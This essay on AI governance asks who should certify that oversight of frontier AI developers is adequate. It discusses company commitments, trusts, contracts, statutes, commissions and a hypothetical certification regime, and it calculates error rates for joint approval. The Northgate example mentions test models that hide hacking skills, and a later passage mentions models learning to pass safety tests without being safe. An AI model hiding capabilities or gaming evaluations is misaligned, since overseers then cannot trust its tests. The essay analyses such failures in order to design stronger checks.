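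In a filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, a day after saying that its newest model probably hadn't. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based the claim in the filing on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Because Anthropic expects to have a model that meets the threshold, it may satisfy half of the condition for being ahead. But it has promised to delay only if it also finds clear evidence that no rival is close, and it did not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or when it expects them.

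This declaration is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company will be more honest about thresholds when less depends on them. Under the old policy, the same finding might have required a pause. But the risk of lawsuits may have prompted the admission as much as the new policy did. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be sued, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

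Anthropic has also held back without having promised to. On November 30, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is real restraint, but it is voluntary, so the company can end it whenever it wants. Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time. He also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic alone would decide whether that condition had been met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that, apart from hosting embedded evaluators, Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

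### OpenAI's charter and the expert panel

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter is a statement of principles, not the legal document that sets up a company.

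OpenAI kept the right to judge whether the other project shared its values, whether it was careful, and how close it was to building AGI. A company that has spent years competing with Anthropic or Google can easily find reasons that neither qualifies. The charter also included no penalty, and it left the details of any assistance to agreements that OpenAI would negotiate after the trigger, when it would have the most to lose.

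OpenAI accepted a much stricter arrangement when the other party was Microsoft. Under their older contracts, some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The panel's verdict would affect how long OpenAI shared revenue with Microsoft and how long Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so neither could trust the other to judge.

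The panel shows that a developer will let outsiders decide a vague and important question about its technology if someone with bargaining power insists. But in April 2026, the companies changed the contract so that the revenue payments would run until 2030 regardless of technical progress, which seems to leave the panel with little or nothing to decide. This was a sensible way to avoid a dispute, though it also shows that the parties to a contract can remove an adjudicator whenever they both agree to. For the public to rely on a safety promise that a developer made by contract, the other party would have to be someone who didn't gain from releasing the developer from it.

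### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic's trust comes closer to a permanent adjudicator. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors but pays them nothing. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. They also receive advance notice of certain major board decisions.

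According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust could elect four of seven directors by October 2026. Because one of its four seats was vacant, the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, which was not a majority. Shareholders had chosen the other three, including the chief executive, who could break a tie.

The planned share sale would change who holds the remaining power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company would have five classes of common stock and sell only one to the public. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust would keep the right to elect and remove most of the board. A company organised by the seven founders would hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other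 directors. Employees would get shares with voting rights only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

This makes the trust more secure against outside investors than it once seemed. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under terms that Anthropic hadn't published. The trust agreement was still private in October 2026. But founders and employees would bear much of the cost of a long pause, and they might sincerely believe that Anthropic has to stay ahead. That makes them closer to the people a commitment needs to bind than to the people who should enforce it.

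The trust's powers also fit this task poorly. It can punish a bad decision afterwards through its choice of directors, but a director it chose in 2024 may see an urgent question in 2027 quite differently from the trustees. And because the trust can't block changes to the RSP, the board could remove the pause commitment again even if Anthropic restored it. Giving the trust a veto over any loosening of the RSP would be a large improvement and would require only a small change to the text.

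### A model clause

Larkfield, the invented company that judged its own oversight, could adopt terms like these. The certifier would have to be someone Larkfield could not pay directly or dismiss.

1. Except to test it, Larkfield will not use or release a covered model until the certifier declares in writing that external oversight of the model meets the published criteria. A covered model is one that plausibly passes a stated threshold of capability.
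2. Larkfield, the certifier, or any outside evaluator with access may declare that a model is plausibly over the threshold. The declaration stands unless the certifier overturns it. The certifier must rule within 45 days and publish its reasons.
3. If a rival without a similar clause is already using or selling a model at least as capable, the certifier may suspend the first term for up to 90 days at a time. Larkfield may then match the rival's model but not exceed it.
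4. Larkfield places 5% of its shares with an independent agent. If an arbitrator finds that it broke the first term or withheld evidence from the certifier, the shares go to a fund for independent evaluation.
5. Larkfield may tighten these terms at any time. It may loosen them only with the certifier's consent and a year's public notice, and no loosening applies to a model already in training. The terms bind its subsidiaries and any buyer.

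If the criteria required an outside body that could block a release, the clause would hold back an American developer immediately, because the United States has no such body. The terms about rivals would then matter a great deal.

If Larkfield waits, a careless rival could take the lead. Suppose waiting would cut the chance that Larkfield causes a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but the rival would gain Larkfield's lost customers, raising the chance that the rival causes one by 0.4 points. Waiting would still be worthwhile. If it raised the rival's risk by 1.5 points, waiting would make the world more dangerous, as Anthropic fears. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, so it matters that the certifier makes the estimate and not the company losing the customers.

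Suspensions would probably be common. If Larkfield had five rivals, and each had a 30% chance of qualifying in a given year, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did. The limit on exceeding the rival's model would still have some value, because it would keep Larkfield from pushing the frontier forward under poor oversight. But models have different strengths, so the certifier would often struggle to decide whether Larkfield's model exceeded the rival's.

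If the clause were only company policy, a new Larkfield board that wanted to drop it could do so in an afternoon. Under the amendment rule, the board would need the certifier's consent and would have to wait a year, which would give employees, customers and legislators time to react. The new directors may be right, as the NIH was when it relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA, and a good certifier could agree with them. The clause is weaker against people who leave, because nothing would bind Larkfield's best researchers if they resigned and started another company.

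The directors could also decide to pay the penalty. If Larkfield is worth $400 billion, the penalty of 5% of its shares would be worth $20 billion, and would grow with the company. If a delay would cost Larkfield $10 billion, the penalty would deter a breach that an arbitrator was sure to discover, but not one with less than a 50% chance of discovery. If the delay would cost $40 billion, a tenth of the company's value, the penalty wouldn't deter a breach even if discovery was certain. The clause therefore protects fairly well against a breach made out of impatience, but poorly against one made because the company's survival is threatened.

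**Larkfield and an evaluator disagree about the trigger.** METR and Anthropic disagreed in this way about the models in use in July 2026. The model clause would have covered those models as soon as METR declared its view, even though, according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR also leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed.

A trigger that requires only that a model is plausibly over the threshold will cause many unnecessary delays. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are over the threshold, and that the plausibility test catches 19 of them but also stops 32 that are under it. If the company must instead conclude that a model is over, suppose it catches 10 and wrongly stops 4. The plausibility test then catches nine more dangerous models but causes 28 more needless delays. If each delay costs $1 billion, that is about $3.1 billion for each extra model caught.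 If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, this cost is worth paying when each of those extra models, used under poor oversight, has more than about a 0.3% chance of causing one.

The clause would not remove the pressure Karnofsky described. Larkfield's staff could no longer settle the question by deciding that a model was under the threshold, but they would have a reason to show the certifier only reassuring evidence. Withholding evidence therefore has to carry the same penalty as using the model.

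### Contract, charter, trust or statute

Larkfield could make the clause binding in several ways, which differ in who can enforce it and who can cancel it:

| Method | Who can enforce it | Who can loosen it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party | Both parties together | The other party may agree to release Larkfield |
| Corporate charter | Shareholders with the right to sue | The board and shareholders, plus any class of shares with a veto | The public usually can't sue |
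| Trust | The trustees, and whoever the trust's terms allow | Whoever the trust's terms allow | Trustees may lack information or face an override |
| Statute | A regulator or court | The legislature | It takes years, and companies can lobby to weaken it |

A contract is the quickest option, and Larkfield could sign one with its insurer or main cloud provider. But courts often refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the other party's loss, and a cloud provider loses little when Larkfield releases a model too early. It may even gain from the extra use of its computers. Placing the shares with an independent agent beforehand might reduce this problem, because nobody would have to win damages from Larkfield, though a court could still object.

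A corporate charter is harder to change, and Larkfield could give a trust a veto over changes to this one clause. Enforcement would still be weak. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose. But in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how it does this, and they seldom want a company to earn less.

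Charity law gives the public a better representative, because a state attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its controlling nonprofit needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and they obtained safety commitments from the company first. Attorneys general cannot use charity law this way with a developer that has never been a charity.

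Only a statute would also bind Larkfield's rivals. The clause would then not need to allow suspensions on account of competitors the law covers, and Larkfield would no longer have to choose between keeping its promise and keeping its competitive position. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one would work this way. A private clause could be useful while Congress decides, and it could expire once an equally strict law took effect, provided that the certifier, not Larkfield, judged whether the law was as strict.

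The clause would be easiest for Larkfield to adopt before it sold shares to the public. If investors thought the clause lowered the company's value by 3%, they would pay 3% less for their shares, and the founders who chose it would bear much of the cost. If Larkfield adopted the clause a year after the sale, people who had bought shares without expecting it would lose that 3%, and they would have good reason to vote against it.

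## Who could certify adequacy instead

Larkfield's clause needs a certifier that Larkfield can't pay or dismiss. A legislature, an executive agency, an independent commission, the courts, licensed private verifiers, an international body or a panel of citizens might do the job. Each has interests or pressures of its own:

| Candidate | Its own conflict | Expertise | Access to evidence | Power | Answers to |
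|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Wants donations, jobs and a national lead | Low | Subpoenas | Can change the law | Voters |
| Executive agency | Serves a government that wants to win a race, buys models and may own shares | Fairly high, including secret knowledge of weapons | Whatever the law allows | Whatever the law allows | President or minister |
| Independent commission | Members may want industry jobs or fear dismissal | Potentially high | Whatever the law allows | Whatever the law allows | Legislature and courts, and in the US the president |
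| Courts | Judges may owe their posts to politicians or donors | Low | Strong, once somebody sues | Strong, but usually after harm | Higher courts |
| Licensed private verifiers | Developers usually pay them | High | By contract or law | Can refuse a certificate | The licensing body |
| International body | Its members compete with one another | Potentially high | Whatever members allow | Weak without the strongest members | Member governments |
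| Citizens' panel | Organisers choose what members hear | Low at first | Through witnesses | Usually advisory | Nobody directly |

### Governments have stakes too

Legislators have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, because voters can remove them. But they also want their country to lead in AI. When Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, he said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A reviewer who delays an American model for three months helps protect the public but may weaken the country's lead. Legislators are also too busy to re-examine an oversight regime every year or so, which makes them better suited to writing the criteria than to applying them.

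An executive agency could employ scientists and give them classified information about weapons. Khan warns that getting such information to CAISI would take security clearances and channels between agencies that don't yet exist in usable form. The larger problem is that the government also buys from the developers. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Officials who are waiting for a new model have a reason to judge the checks on it adequate.

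The government may also become an owner. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes reported talks about giving the government shares in OpenAI. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump later told Time the government might take stakes in both companies.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the federal government a reason to go easy on OpenAI and be strict with its rivals. The 21% federal tax on corporate profits doesn't create the same incentive, because it applies to every developer. If a lenient verdict moved $10 billion of value from Google to OpenAI, tax revenue would hardly change, but the government's shares in OpenAI would gain $500 million.

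Officials could also punish a company by declaring the oversight of it inadequate. The US government has already blacklisted Anthropic once after a dispute, and an agency with the power to judge the oversight of a single company could stop that company's work. It would be safer for the agency to judge a regime that covers every developer, because it couldn't then punish one company without stopping the others.

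The FRONTIER Act would put an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of licensing private verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the post and lets the Commerce Secretary fill it. The Commerce Department promotes American business, so the Secretary would be responsible for both promoting and regulating an industry, much as the old Atomic Energy Commission was. The bill does give some power to people outside the administration, since state attorneys general who opt in could receive developers' reports and help enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

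### What is left of the independent commission

Congress used to keep regulators independent of the president by creating commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. The court reasoned that an agency uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues companies, and that the president must be able to dismiss whoever uses that power.

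The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. A new AI commission would have no such history, and if it could block models, the ruling would very likely apply to it.

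Congress could still require a quorum, or more than a bare majority, before a commission acts. Suppose a commission has five members, three of them from the president's party. If certifying a regime takes four votes, at least one member of the other party has to agree. The president could dismiss both members of the other party, but the remaining three couldn't certify a regime.

This protection works only if a regime counts as inadequate until the commission approves it. OpenAI's blueprint has the opposite default, since a developer may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. If the commission used that default, a president could make every regime count as adequate by dismissing enough members to stop the commission from meeting. The safer default would cause delays, and the Congressional Research Service warns that such voting rules might keep an agency from acting at all.

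Congress could also place the certifier in its own branch of government, like GAO, its audit office. The head of GAO serves for 15 years, and the president can't dismiss them. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress can't let that official carry out laws, so a certifier there could probably only advise. A developer could still make its advice binding on itself by naming the office in a clause like Larkfield's.

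### Courts, verifiers, rivals and citizens

Judges can order a company to hand over evidence, and most have little to gain from the verdict, although presidents choose federal judges and many state judges run for election with donated money. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objects to relying on lawsuits because judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first real standards, based on whichever accidents reached them. Most cases also end in dismissal or settlement, so they produce few rulings to guide others. Ball's own plan would shield certified developers from many lawsuits, but these objections seem right. A court is much better placed to decide whether a certifier followed its published criteria than to set those criteria itself.

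Private verifiers have more expertise, but those that developers pay have a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Ball relies more on the threat of losing a licence. A government commission would audit the verifiers and relicense them periodically, and if it revoked a licence, every developer certified by that verifier would lose its legal protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier that was lax with its other clients. But if a verifier had failed with only one of its five clients, the commission might well decide not to revoke its licence, because doing so would also punish four careful companies.

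The leading members of an international body would be competitors. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt to dangerous AI development, governed by a council that the United States and China would lead. Each country would want strict inspection of the other and lenient inspection of itself. This could be useful, because Chinese inspectors would have no reason to overlook flaws in American oversight. But they would have reasons to exaggerate flaws and look for secrets, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information. They also concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and Ball sees no path to one at present.

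A panel of randomly chosen citizens would have much less at stake than any government or company. Some members would own shares through a pension or worry about losing their jobs to AI, but these interests would differ from person to person. The organisers would have the more serious conflict, because they choose the question and the witnesses. Cambridge's residents did well partly because they heard scientists on both sides. A panel like theirs shouldn't have to work out whether a test can detect a hidden ability, but it could reasonably judge whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

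### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing AI that could outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Over 32,000 people signed within days. The Statement did not name anyone to decide when either condition was met.

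The result of even an honest count of scientists would depend on who was eligible. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 AI researchers in a survey work for developers. If 90% of those 400 and 50% of the other 600 think superintelligence would be safe, then 66% of the whole group think so (360 + 300). Without the developers' employees, the figure is 50%. Someone has to decide whether to include them, and whether 66% would be a broad consensus.

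Public support is also easy to misreport. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll that the institute released with the Statement, in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone with another view, or no opinion, as an opponent. A developer certifying public support could just as easily exaggerate a poll result in the other direction.

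Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* recounts an argument about whether the Statement's missing details matter. Ball called the Statement counterproductive because he thought enforcing it would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can show they care about a goal first and work out a plan later. Tegmark compared the Statement to early calls to ban child labour, which people rightly made before anybody had defined "child" or "labour".

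These replies are a good defence of signing, but a weaker defence of the conditions for ending the ban, because a law against child labour, unlike this ban, doesn't expire when somebody declares it unnecessary. If nobody has named a certifier by the time a developer first thinks it can build superintelligence safely, that developer will probably be the first to announce that scientists agree.

Scher and colleagues wrote their agreement as a practical version of the Statement. Their possible conditions for lifting the halt include years of success by the alignment field in keeping AI systems under control, consensus that its methods work, and strong protection against misuse. They leave the exact conditions open and expect world leaders to weigh the risks, which returns the decision to governments that may want to win the race.

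A citizens' panel could test public support better than an ordinary poll, because its members would have time to hear both sides. If the law required 60 votes out of 100, and half of all citizens would support development after hearing the evidence, a random panel would reach 60 votes only about 3% of the time. The actual chance would be higher, since one persuasive witness or member could sway many votes. Two panels that met separately would make such influence easier to notice.

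### What joint approval can and can't do

Since every candidate has a conflict, a law could require several of them to agree that oversight is adequate. Suppose three certifiers each approve inadequate oversight 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

But the three certifiers may all rely on the same evidence from the developers. Suppose this happens half the time, and they are then right or wrong together. They wrongly approve a bad regime 20% of the time in those cases and 0.8% of the time in the others. The overall rate is 10.4%, so half the benefit of having three certifiers is lost.

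Unanimity also makes it harder for a good regime to pass. If each certifier wrongly rejects a good regime 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of the three rejects it 27.1% of the time. A law could require only two approvals instead:

| Rule | Bad regime approved, independent errors | Bad regime approved, half the cases shared | Good regime rejected, independent errors | Good regime rejected, half the cases shared |
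|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 15.2% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| All three | 0.8% | 10.4% | 27.1% | 18.6% |

Requiring all three certifiers to approve a regime is better than requiring only two if approving a bad regime costs more than about 2.5 times as much as rejecting a good one. This assumes that good and bad regimes are equally common and that the certifiers share evidence half the time. In the earlier example, approving the flawed regime cost the public $190 billion on average, about 24 times the $8 billion cost of rejecting the sound one, so unanimity would be clearly better.

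Adding a fourth certifier would reduce wrongful approvals only from 10.4% to 10.1%, because the fourth would make the same mistake as the others whenever it relied on the same evidence. If the original three shared evidence a tenth of the time instead of half, wrongful approvals would fall to 2.7%. A legislator with money for one improvement should therefore spend it on giving certifiers separate access to evidence.

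Repeated applications could also defeat the rule. A bad regime with a 10.4% chance of approval per application has a 28% chance of being approved at least once in three applications. After a rejection, the problem should have to be fixed before another application.

### How to limit the regress

Certifiers can check one another instead of each needing approval from a higher certifier, which would create an endless chain. A court can overturn an agency's verdict, a legislature can rewrite the criteria the court applies, and voters can replace the legislators. None of them has to be completely trustworthy, as long as someone with different interests can notice and correct their mistakes.

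Published criteria let people with no official role check the verdict against the standard. Separating the five decisions means an organisation that gains control of one doesn't control the whole judgement. Certifiers can't easily hide a weak argument behind a bare yes or no if they have to give reasons and others can appeal.

Certificates that expire help catch mistakes that nobody noticed at first. Suppose an inadequate oversight regime has won approval, and each renewal has a 60% chance of exposing the problem. Only 6.4% of such mistakes would go undetected through three renewals. This assumes that each renewal uses fresh evidence, since reviewers who reread the original file would probably repeat the mistake. A permanent certificate would stay in force until somebody had both the evidence and the will to revoke it.

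Some of the problem remains. The criteria may leave out a danger that nobody has thought of, or every reviewer may trust a test that a model has learned to pass without being safe. During an international crisis, the president, Congress and most of the public might all want to go ahead. Their shared judgement could be wrong, and another layer of certifiers from the same country probably wouldn't help.

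### One regime from application to renewal

Suppose a country creates Northgate, a public office with 150 staff that tests frontier models and can block their release. By law, developers may use new models above a capability threshold only while three certifiers agree that Northgate's oversight is adequate. Different people make the five decisions:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The legislature, after public comment |
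| Choice of reviewers | A clearinghouse, which draws two teams by lot and pays them from a levy on developers |
| Evidence | The reviewers, who have a legal right of access, with a judge to settle disputes over redactions |
| Verdict | A government agency, a board of technical experts and a citizens' panel, which must all approve |
| Revision | The legislature, but no change applies to an application already under way |

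In January, Northgate applies for certification. It publishes an account of its powers, budget and past work, and gives the certifiers a complete version. Under the criteria, it must be able to inspect any model a developer uses. It must also catch at least 16 of 20 problems that reviewers plant, such as a model that hides its hacking skills or a test report with a missing result. An office that normally catches 60% of such problems would pass this test about 5% of the time, and one that normally catches 90% would pass about 96% of the time.

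In February and March, the first team studies Northgate's files and interviews its staff, while the second plants the 20 problems and collects its own records from the developers so the two teams don't rely on the same evidence. Northgate catches 17 of them. But the second team finds that Northgate learns about developers' internal models only from lists the developers write, and that one list left out a model.

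In April, the agency approves Northgate, and so does the citizens' panel, by 68 votes to 32. The technical board refuses because Northgate can't inspect a model it doesn't know about. All three publish their reasons. Larkfield, which wants to use its next model, appeals, arguing that the criteria cover only models offered to the public. The court can't redo the technical work, but it can review whether the board applied the criteria correctly. Within 30 days it upholds the refusal, because the criteria cover any model a developer uses.

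Between July and September, the legislature gives Northgate the right to search developers' computing records, Northgate applies again, and the reviewers recheck only what failed and what the new power affects. All three certifiers approve. The certificate lasts 18 months but ends early if Northgate loses over a fifth of its technical staff.

A year later, the clearinghouse draws new reviewers, who plant 20 new problems. Northgate catches 14. Its testers are as good as before, but developers now finish a major model every five weeks instead of every ten, and the testers have been cutting their work short. The certificate expires the following March, without anyone having to accuse Northgate of misconduct or persuade a minister to revoke it. Models that Northgate has already cleared stay in use, but developers can't use new ones above the threshold until Northgate hires more testers and passes.

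### Speed, expertise and foreign competition

Northgate needed about eight months to win approval, which is a long time in AI development. But the certifiers were judging a regime that would cover every model for 18 months, so the procedure wouldn't add eight months to each release. A government could also start the procedure before any model reached the threshold. If the certifiers fell behind, they could use the default that Khan suggests for CAISI, a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission. None of this would help much if dangerous models arrived before anyone had built a regime worth certifying. Developers would then have to wait, even with some models that were harmless and valuable.

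The shortage of experts is harder to answer. Khan notes that a draft House bill implied funding for CAISI of roughly $100 million a year. If each specialist cost $500,000 in pay and overheads, that budget would cover 200 people and leave nothing for secure computers. Northgate, its reviewers, the technical board and the developers would all compete for the same people. The court and the citizens' panel don't need their own laboratories, but if they rely on the technical board's experts, they are likely to repeat its mistakes.

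AI could do some of the reviewing, and Ball expects private regulators to discover this. But a certifier that used Larkfield's model to examine evidence about Larkfield would again be depending on the company. It could instead run the same evidence through models from several developers and have people investigate where the answers differed. Because there are so few experts, a country might also do better to start with two well-staffed certifiers than three weak ones.

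Foreign rivals would not have to wait for Northgate. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An eight-month delay for every American model could therefore use up the whole lead. This is a strong reason to begin certification early and apply it only to models above a high threshold, but a weaker reason to let the government skip the procedure, because a government that fears losing its lead is especially likely to call poor oversight adequate.

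The United States and China could also review each other's regimes without first creating a global authority. Each would let a small team from the other country plant problems in its testing system and report how many the testers caught. The teams would use models built for the purpose, so no company would have to reveal its own. If the Chinese team reported that American testers had caught 9 of 20 problems, while American reviewers counted 17, the two sides could examine the disputed cases together without having to trust each other's overall verdict.
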